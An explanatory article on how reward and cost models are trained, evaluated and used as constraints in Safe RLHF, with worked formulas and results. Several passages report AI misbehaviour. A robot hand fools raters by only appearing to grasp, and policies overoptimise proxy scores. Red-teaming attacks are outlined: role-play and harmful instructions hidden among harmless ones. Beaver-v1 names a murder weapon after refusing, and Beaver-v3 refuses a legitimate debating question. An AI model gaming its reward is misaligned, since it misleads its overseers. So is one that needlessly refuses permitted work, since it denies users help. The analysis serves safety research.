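# Reward models and cost models as critics in the training, search and evaluation of safe language-model output

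## Reward models, cost models and critics: the basic terms

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number for how helpful the response is. A cost model takes the same input and outputs a number for how harmful the response is, where positive means harmful and negative means safe. Developers use both models to train language models, to pick or steer a language model's answers while people are using it, and to grade the result. Both are trained on human judgements and then used in place of them, because a training run produces too many responses for people to read them all.

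*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses the request "How to become a serial killer" to illustrate why helpfulness and harmlessness need separate scores. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks. The other complies with a full, well-organized response. An annotator asked which is better must choose between the less harmful answer and the more helpful one, and the label does not record the reason for the choice. A refusal preferred for its safety gets the same label as one preferred for its usefulness, so a single score trained on thousands of such labels will mix the two qualities in whatever proportion the annotators happened to weigh them.

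Dai and colleagues therefore asked annotators to compare each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to mark each answer separately as safe or harmful. For comparison, they also collected labels the ordinary way, with a single question. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time on the single question, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The gain is modest, and people still disagreed in roughly a third of cases even when the question was clear. The effect on training was clearer. A model trained on the single-question labels became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under the two-question scheme.

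Helpfulness and harmlessness do not always conflict. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that a model trained with a reward model but no cost model beat the starting model on harmlessness in 60.7% of comparisons. Training with both a reward model and a cost model under the Safe RLHF method raised that figure to 76.5%. Training for helpfulness therefore brings some improvement in safety, and the conflict is sharpest on requests like the one above, where the helpful answer is the harmful one.

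### Learning from preferences

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) maps the other terms onto text generation. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the new state is the text with that token added. From "The color of the sky" the model might produce "is", then "blue", and continue until it ends the response or reaches the length limit. Every part of this process except the reward is known exactly. A chat reply doesn't end in a clear result like the win or loss in a game of Go, so someone has to build the reward from data.

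Reward models are usually built as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collect human feedback on a model's outputs, fit a reward model that imitates the feedback, and adjust the policy so that its outputs score well. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) popularised the modern form. Human overseers watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one or called them equal, and the researchers left out pairs that an overseer could not compare. Comparisons are popular because most people can choose between two answers more easily than they can write a good one.

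A comparison is not yet a score. The bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that assumes each response to a prompt x has a hidden score R, and that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a person prefers one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(x, A)) / (exp(R(x, A)) + exp(R(x, B))) = σ(R(x, A) − R(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Chess uses the same principle, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Fitting a reward model means adjusting the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

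The formula depends only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. That is tolerable for helpfulness, where the aim is only a higher score, but a safety limit has to be measured from a fixed point. Dai and colleagues therefore add safe-or-harmful labels when they train the cost model, so that its zero falls at the boundary between safe and harmful responses.

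The other is that a comparison records which response won but not by how much. In an example from Casper and colleagues, the evaluator always rates one kind of answer at 1. Another kind is worth 10, but the evaluator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise rates it at 0. Comparisons favour the first kind 60% of the time, although the second kind's average rating is 4.

### The reference model and the KL penalty

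Training a policy only to maximise a reward model's score tends to go wrong. Casper and colleagues note that language models trained this way often end up writing nonsense, because some nonsense happens to score well. A reward model learns from a limited range of text, mostly written by earlier versions of the policy, and its scores are least reliable outside that range. If text outside the range scores highly, training will push the policy towards it.

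Developers limit how far the policy moves during training by comparing it with a reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from the start of this phase of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between the two. For each token in a response the policy writes, one divides the policy's probability for that token by the reference model's and takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the sum of these logarithms over a response, averaged over the policy's responses. Training subtracts the KL divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the reward. For example, if the policy gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the token lowers the reward by about 0.14 points.

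The reference model can change between training rounds. Dai and colleagues trained in three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Alpaca-7B was the reference in the first round, and the resulting model was the reference in the second. Each round could therefore move the model some distance from that round's reference, and these changes could add up to a larger distance from Alpaca-7B.

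The penalty also has a drawback, because it pulls the policy towards the reference model's behaviour, whether good or bad. Casper and colleagues call a base model trained on web text a convenient starting point rather than a principled one. The penalty limits the policy's distance from the reference model, which is only a rough guide to whether the scores can still be trusted.

### Three things called a critic

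Researchers use the word "critic" loosely for several kinds of model that assess text. These models differ in their inputs and outputs.

| Critic | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer (a reward model or a cost model) | A prompt and a finished response | One number for helpfulness, or one for harmfulness |
| Value critic | A prompt and an unfinished response | A forecast of the score that the finished response will get |
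| Judge | A prompt and one or more finished responses | A verdict that serves only to grade, such as which response is safer |

Scorers are usually language models with a small alteration. Dai and colleagues started with LLaMA-7B, a model the same size as their policy. They replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with a layer that has a single output. They did this twice, once for reward and once for cost.

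A scorer gives its score only at the last token. For a response of 300 tokens, the training algorithm therefore has no direct signal of which tokens earned the score. A value critic helps by estimating, at each point, the score to come. If the estimate rises after a token, that token probably helped. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Dai and colleagues used, relies on these estimates, but Sun and van der Schaar list several newer methods that do without a value critic and use the scores of complete samples. Value critics can also estimate costs. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, defines the cost value of a state as the expected total cost from that state onward, where later costs can count for less.

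Such a forecast depends on the policy that will finish the response. Suppose a response to a dangerous request begins "That depends on", and from there the policy declines 70% of the time, at a cost of −3, and complies 30% of the time, at a cost of +4. The correct forecast is −0.9, which is below zero and so counts as safe, even though 30% of the continuations are harmful. For a policy that always complies from the same point, the correct forecast is +4. A scorer's output doesn't depend on the policy in this way, because the text it scores is already complete.

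A judge may be a person, a general-purpose language model or another scorer. Dai and colleagues used all three. Human evaluators and GPT-4 compared two models' answers to the same prompt for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores. They also trained a "unified" reward model and cost model on preference data from all three rounds and used them for quick grading, but not for training the policy. A held-out scorer is one that developers use only for evaluation, not for training or selection.

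A network's status as an independent judge depends on how people use it and can change. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same two unified scorers as the training signal for Pythia-70m, a much smaller language model. They are no longer independent judges of that model, although the networks themselves have not changed.

### Reward under a limit on cost

A developer has to decide how to combine the two scores. They can be added with a fixed weight, which sets in advance how many points of helpfulness offset one point of harm. In safe reinforcement learning, developers mostly set an upper limit on harm instead.

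The mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that moves from state to state by its actions and collects rewards on the way. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit. A policy is feasible if its expected costs stay within all the limits, and the problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. For a language model with one cost, it reads:

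maximise E(R(x, y)) subject to E(C(x, y)) ≤ d

E is the average over prompts x and the policy's responses y, R is the reward, C is the cost, and d is the cost limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the Safe RLHF problem this way, with β times the KL divergence subtracted from the reward. The limit applies to the average cost, not to each response. Dai and colleagues first formulated the constraint as a cost of zero or less for every response, but replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee the stricter condition.

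Papers on safe reinforcement learning generally credit the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which states the problem in the form above, cites the book for the theory, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still takes its definition from it. Beutler and Ross's *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (1985) had already studied how to maximise average reward over time under a hard limit on average cost.

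Cost is harder to measure in language than in control problems. In a typical robot benchmark, the reward is speed and the cost is collisions, which a simulator can count, but no instrument can count the harm in a paragraph of text. For language, both R and C in the formula are learned networks, so a policy that meets the limit according to the cost model may not meet it in fact.

### Training, search and evaluation

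The scorers are used at three stages. In training, an algorithm uses their scores to update the policy's weights. In search, which happens while the model is in use, the weights stay fixed and the scores determine which of several responses the user sees or how an unfinished response continues. Sun and van der Schaar consider this a distinctive advantage of an explicit reward model, and compare it to the way Go programs use value estimates to search through possible moves. In evaluation, people use the scores, presented in a table or chart, to decide whether the model is good enough.

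At each of these stages, a proxy stands in for human judgement. The proxy score is the number the scorer returns, and true quality is how a careful human judge would rate the same response. The two differ for more than one reason. A scorer can make mistakes on text unlike its training data. It can also accurately reproduce labels that are themselves wrong, since annotators are often hurried and have incomplete information. Casper and colleagues describe how researchers tried to train a robotic hand to grasp an object, using human feedback on two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer so that it appeared to be grasping the object, and the human raters approved because they could not tell the difference.

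The reward model and the cost model are both proxies, and either can be wrong. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the learned reward and cost "surrogate signals" and lists distributional shift and overfitting among their weaknesses. Such errors matter more when the scores are optimised than when they are only used for measurement, because optimisation favours high scores whatever their cause. Too much optimisation can make true quality fall while the proxy score rises, which is known as overoptimisation.

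Evaluation can miss the problem. Casper and colleagues point out that reward models are normally evaluated with the same signal used to train them, human approval, so failures in training and evaluation will tend to coincide. The failures are even more closely linked when the same network is used for training, search and evaluation. Suppose the cost model wrongly scores a harmful response below zero, a false acceptance. In training, the cost model does not steer the policy away from similar responses. In search, the response passes the safety check, and in evaluation it counts as safe.

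## How the two scorers are trained and how accurate they are

A cost model's rate of false acceptances depends first on the labels it learned from. Dai and colleagues took their labelling procedure from a companion project, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Annotators first check a prompt and its response against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, terrorism and child abuse. They label the pair "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. They judge the pair as a whole, so a question about shoplifting can be part of a safe pair if the answer discourages theft.

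Annotators then see one prompt with several responses, each already labelled for safety, and rank the responses twice. They ignore harm when ranking for helpfulness, but when ranking for harmlessness they must place every safe response above every harmful one. A prompt with k responses yields k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt, so each prompt yields 3 to 15 pairs.

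The researchers' data partner tested about 200 candidates and kept 70 annotators who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers. The researchers then rechecked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted it only if they agreed with 90% of the labels. They agreed with fewer than 80% when annotators gave a single combined preference instead of answering separate questions. Even on the separate questions, annotators agreed with one another in only about two thirds of cases.

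The larger release of BeaverTails has labels for 333,963 prompt–response pairs and shows less benefit from asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Its annotators agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, close to the 61.65% that Dai and colleagues found for the combined question. The figures come from different batches of data, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that splitting the question does not make the comparisons easy. Annotators agreed more often, 81.68% of the time, when they only had to choose between safe and harmful.

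*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) extended the scheme to 19 categories and three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived and needs no outside help, moderate harm usually breaks the law, and severe harm does lasting damage to whole groups. People and an AI system labelled the data together. The dataset has 166,800 comparisons, with both combined and separate preferences, and the researchers trained three small models on each kind. The models' win rates against their starting points were 3 to 6 percentage points higher on helpfulness with separate preferences than with combined ones. On harmlessness, the gain was more than 5 points for two of the models and 0.4 points for the third. However, the training method also differed, because only separate preferences allow a cost model. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) trains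 on a 10,000-example version of the dataset.

### The two loss functions

A loss function measures how badly a network's scores fit the labels, and training adjusts the network to make the loss smaller. For the reward model, let y_w be the response that annotators found more helpful and y_l the other one. The loss is

L_R = −E[log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))]

This loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability from the previous section. If the better response leads by two points, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. A tie adds 0.69, and a two-point lead for the worse response adds 2.13.

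The cost model starts from the same formula, but here y_w is the more harmful response, because a higher cost means more harm. Dai and colleagues then add two terms that use the safety labels. The sign s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one:

L_C = −E[log σ(C(x, y_w) − C(x, y_l))] − E[log σ(s_w · C(x, y_w)) + log σ(s_l · C(x, y_l))]

The extra terms also compare responses, but against an imaginary response y₀ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and harmful and has a cost of zero. A harmful response should rank as more harmful than y₀, and the Bradley–Terry probability of that is σ(C − 0), or σ(C). A safe response should rank as less harmful than y₀, with probability σ(0 − C), or σ(−C). These are the two label terms. Nobody has to write y₀, because the formula uses only its cost, which is zero by definition.

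Take a harmful response with a cost of 1.2 and a safe one with a cost of −0.8:

| What the term rewards | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful response scores above the safe one | −log σ(1.2 + 0.8) | 0.13 |
| The harmful response scores above zero | −log σ(1.2) | 0.26 |
| The safe response scores below zero | −log σ(0.8) | 0.37 |
| Total | | 0.76 |

If both costs rise by two points, they become 3.2 and 1.2. The ranking term stays at 0.13 because it depends only on the gap between the costs, which hasn't changed. But the safe response's cost is now above zero, so its label term rises to 1.46, which brings the total to 1.63.

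In the second and third rounds of training, Dai and colleagues also added a small penalty on the square of every score to both models' losses. The penalty keeps the scores from growing without limit. It is also the only part of the reward model's loss that depends on the general level of the scores.

### Accuracy on held-back labels

Dai and colleagues trained new scorers in each of their three rounds. They tested these scorers, and the unified pair they used for grading, on labelled examples outside the training data. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that a scorer puts in the same order as the annotators. Safety classification accuracy is the share of responses that the cost model scores on the correct side of zero.

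| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safety classification | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The ranking figures look low partly because human disagreement limits how high they could go. If two annotators each pick the better response with probability p and make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 69.00% agreement on helpfulness implies that p is about 81%, so even a perfect scorer would match only about 81% of the helpfulness labels. The same calculation for harmlessness gives about 79%. Quality checks probably made the final labels somewhat more accurate, which would raise these limits. Even so, the single-round scorers are not far below the highest accuracy possible with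 their labels.

Safety classification accuracy fell by about 11 points after the first round. From the second round on, the researchers added red-teaming prompts, which are meant to make the model misbehave, and used responses from a model that had already been through safety training. These data probably contain fewer blatant cases and more borderline ones. If so, the lower figures better indicate how a cost model performs on the output of a reasonably safe language model.

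The cost model is much better at classifying responses as harmful or safe than at ranking them by harmfulness. In the first round it misranked 25.5% of pairs but put only 4.4% of responses on the wrong side of zero, the boundary between safe and harmful. A pair with one harmful and one safe response can be misranked only if at least one of them is on the wrong side, which can be true of at most about 9% of pairs. So at least about two thirds of the ranking errors must come from pairs in which both responses were safe or both were harmful.

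### What the errors mean for a threshold

An accuracy of 85.83% means that the cost model gives about 142 of every 1,000 responses a score with the wrong sign. The figure doesn't show how many of these errors are harmful responses accepted and how many are safe responses rejected, and that balance depends on how many responses are harmful. If the model has the same error rate on harmful and safe responses, and 500 of 1,000 are harmful, it accepts 71 harmful responses and 429 safe ones, so one accepted response in seven is harmful. At the same error rate, if only 20 are harmful, it accepts about 3 of them and rejects 139 safe responses, so nearly nine in ten of its rejections are wrong.

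A developer can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. A threshold of −3 lets through fewer harmful responses than a threshold of 0 but rejects more safe ones. Dai and colleagues lowered their limit on average cost from 0 to −3 after the first round.

The sign of a cost carries useful information, but a large value doesn't prove that the sign is right. Formally, σ(C) is the probability that a response is more harmful than the borderline one, so a cost of 1.2 would mean a 77% chance of harm, and a cost of 10 would mean a chance of error of about 1 in 22,000. The cost models in the table above were wrong between 4% and 15% of the time, and even average costs can be around 10 in size. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, scored five responses to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts, using the evaluation method of Dai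 and colleagues. A model without safety training had an average cost of 10.63, with a reported spread of ±19.72, and the first-round Safe RLHF model averaged −11.64, with a spread of ±10.14.

### Using a safety classifier as the cost

Dai and colleagues also tried a simpler design, an ordinary classifier trained on the safe and harmful labels without the rankings. They used the classifier's logit (its raw output before conversion to a probability) as the cost during training, and report that this improved harmlessness significantly less than their cost model did.

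In a related test, Ji, Liu and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm, and took either the highest or the average probability as the cost. They then used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's responses with those of Alpaca-7B, the starting model.

| Source of the cost | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model with rankings and labels | 85.57% | 82.57% |
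| Highest of 14 classifier probabilities | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Average of 14 classifier probabilities | 69.43% | 59.07% |

They suggest that the average did worst because the number of categories a response falls into is a poor guide to how harmful it is. A response can be mildly harmful in several categories or severely harmful in one. A single classifier has a similar problem because its output reflects the estimated probability that a response is harmful, not the severity of the harm. An obvious insult and a working bomb recipe can get similar scores because both are clearly harmful, although the recipe is far worse. Rankings add information about severity, even if the cost model learns it imperfectly.

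If the cost model is trained on the rankings alone, without the labels, its zero has no meaning, so training has no limit to check the average cost against. Dai and colleagues note that the method then reduces to weighing reward against cost at a fixed ratio.

### The case against preference-trained costs

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, reach the opposite conclusion and train their cost model on labels alone. They added a classification layer to LLaMA-2-7B-chat and trained only that layer and the model's last six layers. Their 2,500 training examples include many safe responses that contain alarming words, such as educational answers about ethical hacking. Annotators marked a response as unsafe if it contained information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user seemed to intend. The model outputs a number between 0 and 1, with safe responses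 near 0, so the boundary between safe and unsafe is 0.5 instead of zero.

They object to rankings because of pairs in which both responses are safe. The ranking term still pushes up the cost of the less safe response, and they argue that enough such pairs will push it above zero. In their example, one safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and annotators always judge another safe response more harmful. K responses produce K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but, by their count, only K safety labels. With five responses, comparisons outnumber labels two to one, and the best-fitting cost for the less safe response is about +0.1, so the model would classify it as harmful despite its safe label.

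This count does not match the loss that Dai and colleagues wrote down, which has two label terms for every pair, so the number of label terms grows as fast as the number of comparisons. With one label term per comparison in the same example, the best-fitting cost is −0.45, which is still safe. This result does not depend on the chosen numbers, because at a cost of exactly zero, the label term pushes a safe response's cost down with a gradient of 0.5, while a comparison with any response whose cost is below zero pushes it up with a gradient of less than 0.5.

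Another example in the paper has a similar error. A safe response has a cost of −0.92 and a harmful one has a cost of 2.61, which is the right order, but the paper gives a loss of 12.21. Its calculation puts the safe response in the formula's position for the more harmful one. Swapping them gives a loss of about 0.44.

The objection that the cost model reacts to words instead of meaning is harder to dismiss because it is based on tests. In one test, the prompt asked how a character in a novel could realistically pick a lock, and the response advised calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model scored the response 0.80, on the harmful side, while the new model scored it 0.05. The Safe RLHF cost model also scored a plain refusal as harmful, at 0.70, when the refusal called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

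Pandit and colleagues looked for the same fault on XSTest, a public set of 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording and 200 harmful ones. The Safe RLHF language model responded to all 450, and human judges and both cost models assessed the responses. The human judges counted 221 proper answers to the harmless prompts and 179 proper refusals of the harmful ones. The new cost model's counts were 225 and 187. The Safe RLHF cost model's counts were 18 and 14, so it rejected most of the refusals that people considered correct.

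On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model caught all 534 harmful responses but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was therefore 57.8%, far below the 84.54% to 95.62% that Dai and colleagues report for their cost models. A misplaced boundary between safe and harmful scores would produce this pattern of errors, but a different version of the model or a different score scale might too. The new cost model, retrained on the Safe RLHF training data for this comparison, scored 97.0%. Both results come from the team that built the new model, so the 57.8% needs independent confirmation before it replaces the original figures.

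Another of their experiments measured false acceptance. The Safe RLHF language model answered 1,000 prompts, and human experts checked the responses that each cost model had accepted. The Safe RLHF cost model accepted 94, of which 8 (8.5%) were unsafe. The new cost model accepted 786, of which 72 (9.2%) were unsafe. The new model accepts far more safe responses, but a response it accepts is about as likely to be unsafe, and it let through nine times as many unsafe responses in total.

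The two teams also disagree about which cost model works better in training. Dai and colleagues found a classifier inferior. Pandit and colleagues kept the Safe RLHF training method but replaced the cost model with their classifier, and the share of responses that human evaluators judged safe rose from 64.0% to 75.3%. The training data may explain the difference better than the loss function, since Pandit and colleagues chose their examples to separate alarming words from harmful content. Testing both losses on those examples would help settle the question.

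### Harms outside a scorer's definition

A safety scorer can also fail because it was trained on a narrower definition of harm. In 2024, Ji, Hong and colleagues ran four existing moderation tools on their new dataset. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged only 5% of the unsafe exchanges and Google's Perspective API 11%, although both rarely flagged safe ones. Meta's Llama Guard caught 59% and Llama Guard 2 caught 87%. A classifier trained on the new dataset caught 94%, but it had an advantage because its training and test labels were of the same kind.

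Perspective mainly detects toxic language, such as insults and threats, which a polite explanation of how to commit fraud doesn't contain. Even the classifier trained on the new data had more trouble grading severity, assigning the correct level to only 64% of the severe cases and 47% of the minor ones.

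## Training a model to maximise reward under a cost limit

Once the reward model and the cost model are ready, developers freeze both and begin training the policy. They want the highest average reward they can get while the average cost stays within the limit d. Gradient training needs a single number to improve, so it can't take a limit as it stands. Dai and colleagues use the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight:

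min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of [−J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ)]

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, J_R is its average reward, and J_C is its average cost minus the limit d. Training changes θ to make the bracket smaller and λ to make it larger. As a result, λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls towards zero once the cost drops below it.

The value of λ can change which of two answers training favours. For example, a harmful answer to a prompt might have a reward of 6 and a cost of 4, while a safe answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −3. When λ is 0.2, reward minus λ times cost is 5.2 for the harmful answer and 1.6 for the safe one, so training favours the harmful answer. When λ is 1, the scores are 2 and 4, so training favours the safe answer, as it does whenever λ is above about 0.71.

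### The networks in memory

Safe RLHF keeps six networks in use while it trains the policy:

| Network | Role | Does it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores each finished response for helpfulness | No |
| Cost model | Scores each finished response for harmfulness | No |
| Reward value critic | Forecasts the reward from an unfinished response | Yes |
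| Cost value critic | Forecasts the cost from an unfinished response | Yes |

λ itself is a single number. The two scorers are the same size as the policy, about 7 billion parameters. If the value critics are too, the six networks hold about 42 billion parameters, or 84 gigabytes at two bytes each. The three networks that change need further memory for their gradients and for the optimiser's records.

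### One training step

The policy first generates two responses to each prompt in the batch. Dai and colleagues set the sampling temperature at 1.2, which makes unlikely words somewhat more likely and the responses more varied.

The reward model and the cost model then read each finished response. Each returns one number, which the algorithm assigns to the last token, and every earlier token gets zero. The KL penalty, by contrast, applies to every token. If k_t is the logarithm of the policy's probability for token t divided by the reference model's, the adjusted reward and cost are

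r̂_t = r_t − (β/2) · k_t

ĉ_t = c_t + (β/2) · k_t

The penalty is in both formulas so that its weight does not depend on λ. The algorithm later combines reward and cost as r̂ − λĉ and divides by 1 + λ. The combination contains (β/2)(1 + λ)k_t, so after the division the penalty has a weight of β/2, which is 0.05 when β is 0.1. If the whole penalty were in the reward, its weight would be β/(1 + λ), and every increase in λ would let the policy move further from the reference model.

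Next, the algorithm estimates an advantage for each token, which is how much higher or lower the outcome was than the value critic predicted. Suppose the cost value critic predicts a cost of 1.5 partway through a response, and the next few words turn the response into a refusal, lowering the prediction to −2. Those words have a cost advantage of about −3.5. Generalised advantage estimation, the method that Dai and colleagues use, makes this comparison at each token and adds the differences found at later tokens, with less weight on those further ahead. The algorithm does this separately for reward and cost. It also trains the value critics on the batch to make their predictions more accurate.

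The policy update uses both sets of advantages:

L_R = −E[min(ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 0.9, 1.1) · A_t)]

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − (η / (1 + λ_k)) · ∇[L_R − λ_k · L_C] − η · γ · ∇L_PTX

A_t is the reward advantage of token t, and ρ_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated it. L_C has the same form but uses cost advantages, η is the step size, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The clip function holds ρ_t between 0.9 and 1.1, so raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 10% brings no further gain. Dividing by 1 + λ makes the reward and cost weights add up to one, so a large λ changes their balance without making the whole step larger.

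The last term, L_PTX, rewards the policy for continuing to reproduce ordinary text, which protects its general ability. This term normally uses pre-training data, but Dai and colleagues had no access to LLaMA's, so they used the instruction data used to train Alpaca-7B.

The clipping in the cost term has a flaw, at least as the formula is written. Clipping is meant to stop a single batch from changing the policy too far, but the minus sign in front of L_C reverses its effect. The update can keep lowering a costly token's probability after it falls below 0.9 times its old value, while a costly token whose probability has already risen above 1.1 times its old value gets no correction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* avoids this problem by first subtracting λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage, then clipping once.

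### Updating λ

After the policy update, the algorithm adjusts λ:

ln λ_{k+1} = ln λ_k + α · λ_k · J_C(θ_k)

α is the step size for λ. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero. To estimate J_C, Dai and colleagues keep a moving average of the cost model's recent scores and compare it with the limit.

The three updates below use invented average costs, with the limit of −3 and α of 0.04 from the third training round. λ starts at 1.

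| Average cost | Excess over the limit | Change in ln λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +2 | 0.04 × 1 × 2 = +0.080 | 1.083 |
| −2 | +1 | 0.04 × 1.083 × 1 = +0.043 | 1.131 |
| −8 | −5 | 0.04 × 1.131 × (−5) = −0.226 | 0.902 |

An average cost of −1 is on the safe side of zero but still exceeds a limit of −3, so λ rises. Cost makes up 53% of the combined weight after the second update and 47% after the third.

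Because λ also appears on the right-hand side of the rule, it changes faster when it is large. With the first-round α of 0.01 and an average cost that stays ten points above the limit, λ would rise from 1 to about 9.7 in ten updates and pass 300 after two more. Starting from 0.01, it would need nearly a thousand updates to reach 1. In a real run, the cost should fall as λ rises, which slows the increase. But the rule sets no upper limit on λ, and λ may respond slowly to new harm after a long safe period.

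### Three rounds from Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B partly because it was not yet safe. It gave both harmful and harmless answers, sometimes to the same prompt, so comparing its answers was informative. Human annotators judged 53.08% of its responses to their evaluation prompts harmful.

The first round, which produced Beaver-v1, used prompts mainly from public safety datasets. Before each of the next two rounds, team members wrote prompts to attack the latest model and added the successful ones to the training set.

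Some attacks used role-play or requests for the good sides of something bad. Others hid a harmful instruction among several harmless ones. Beaver-v1 also tended to refuse and then answer anyway. When a researcher asked for the ideal murder weapon, it declined, recommended a small concealed knife or a semi-automatic gun, and declined again. Beaver-v3 simply refused. It also refused to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, a question that Beaver-v2 had answered and that a debating student might reasonably ask.

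The researchers changed several settings between rounds:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size for λ (α) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on the original instruction data (γ) | 8 | 2 | 1 |

By the end of the third round, the share of harmful responses had fallen to 2.45%. In human comparisons, Beaver-v3's Elo score was 363.86 points above Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 237.98 points above it for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, Beaver-v3 would therefore win about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 points for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness, so people saw a much larger gain in helpfulness than GPT-4 did.

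The whole procedure produced the fall from 53% to 2.45%. The experiment doesn't show how much of it came from λ, because each round also brought new prompts, new labels and new scorers. The evaluation prompts covered the same 14 categories of harm as the labels and included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, so they were close to what the model had trained on. All were single questions, not conversations.

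### Fixed weights compared with a moving λ

To isolate the contribution of λ, Dai and colleagues trained models on reward minus ν times cost, with the weight ν fixed throughout. They tried seven values: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 and below improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but both models did worse than the one trained with a λ that changed during training.

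Their explanation is that a fixed weight can't adjust as the policy changes. Early in training, the policy gives many harmful answers and needs a strong penalty. Once the policy is within the cost limit, the same penalty keeps pushing the cost down, which reduces helpfulness to gain more safety than the limit requires. A moving λ shrinks at that point, so the reward has more influence on the update.

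In theory, though, a fixed weight can reach the same end point. For any fixed λ, the policy that best balances reward, cost and KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · exp((R − λC)/β), where π_ref is the reference model's probability. At one particular λ, this policy also solves the constrained problem. Adjusting λ during training is a way to search for that value. Fixed weights of 1 and 2 fell short, perhaps because the best weight lay between the tested values, or because the result of a short training run depends on the path taken as well as the end point. Seven runs are too few to distinguish these explanations.

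Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, ran a similar comparison on Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. They trained it with several fixed weights, then used the same values as starting points for a moving λ. With fixed weights, the win rates for helpfulness and safety rose and fell steeply as the weight changed, and the model produced gibberish at the extremes. With a moving λ, both win rates stayed near 70% from every starting point. This suggests that developers who use a moving λ don't need to search carefully for the right weight.

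The developer still has to tune the limit, the starting λ and its step size, and Dai and colleagues changed all three after the first round. A cost limit is at least easier to reason about than a weight. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots that act on images and spoken or written commands, points out that under a fixed weight a high enough reward can outweigh any violation, so the weight doesn't enforce a limit.

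### Oscillation and collapse

A moving λ responds to past costs. By the time the average cost has come down to the limit, λ has been rising for a while and is near its peak, so the cost continues to fall, past the limit. λ then falls, training puts more weight on reward again, and the cost drifts back up.

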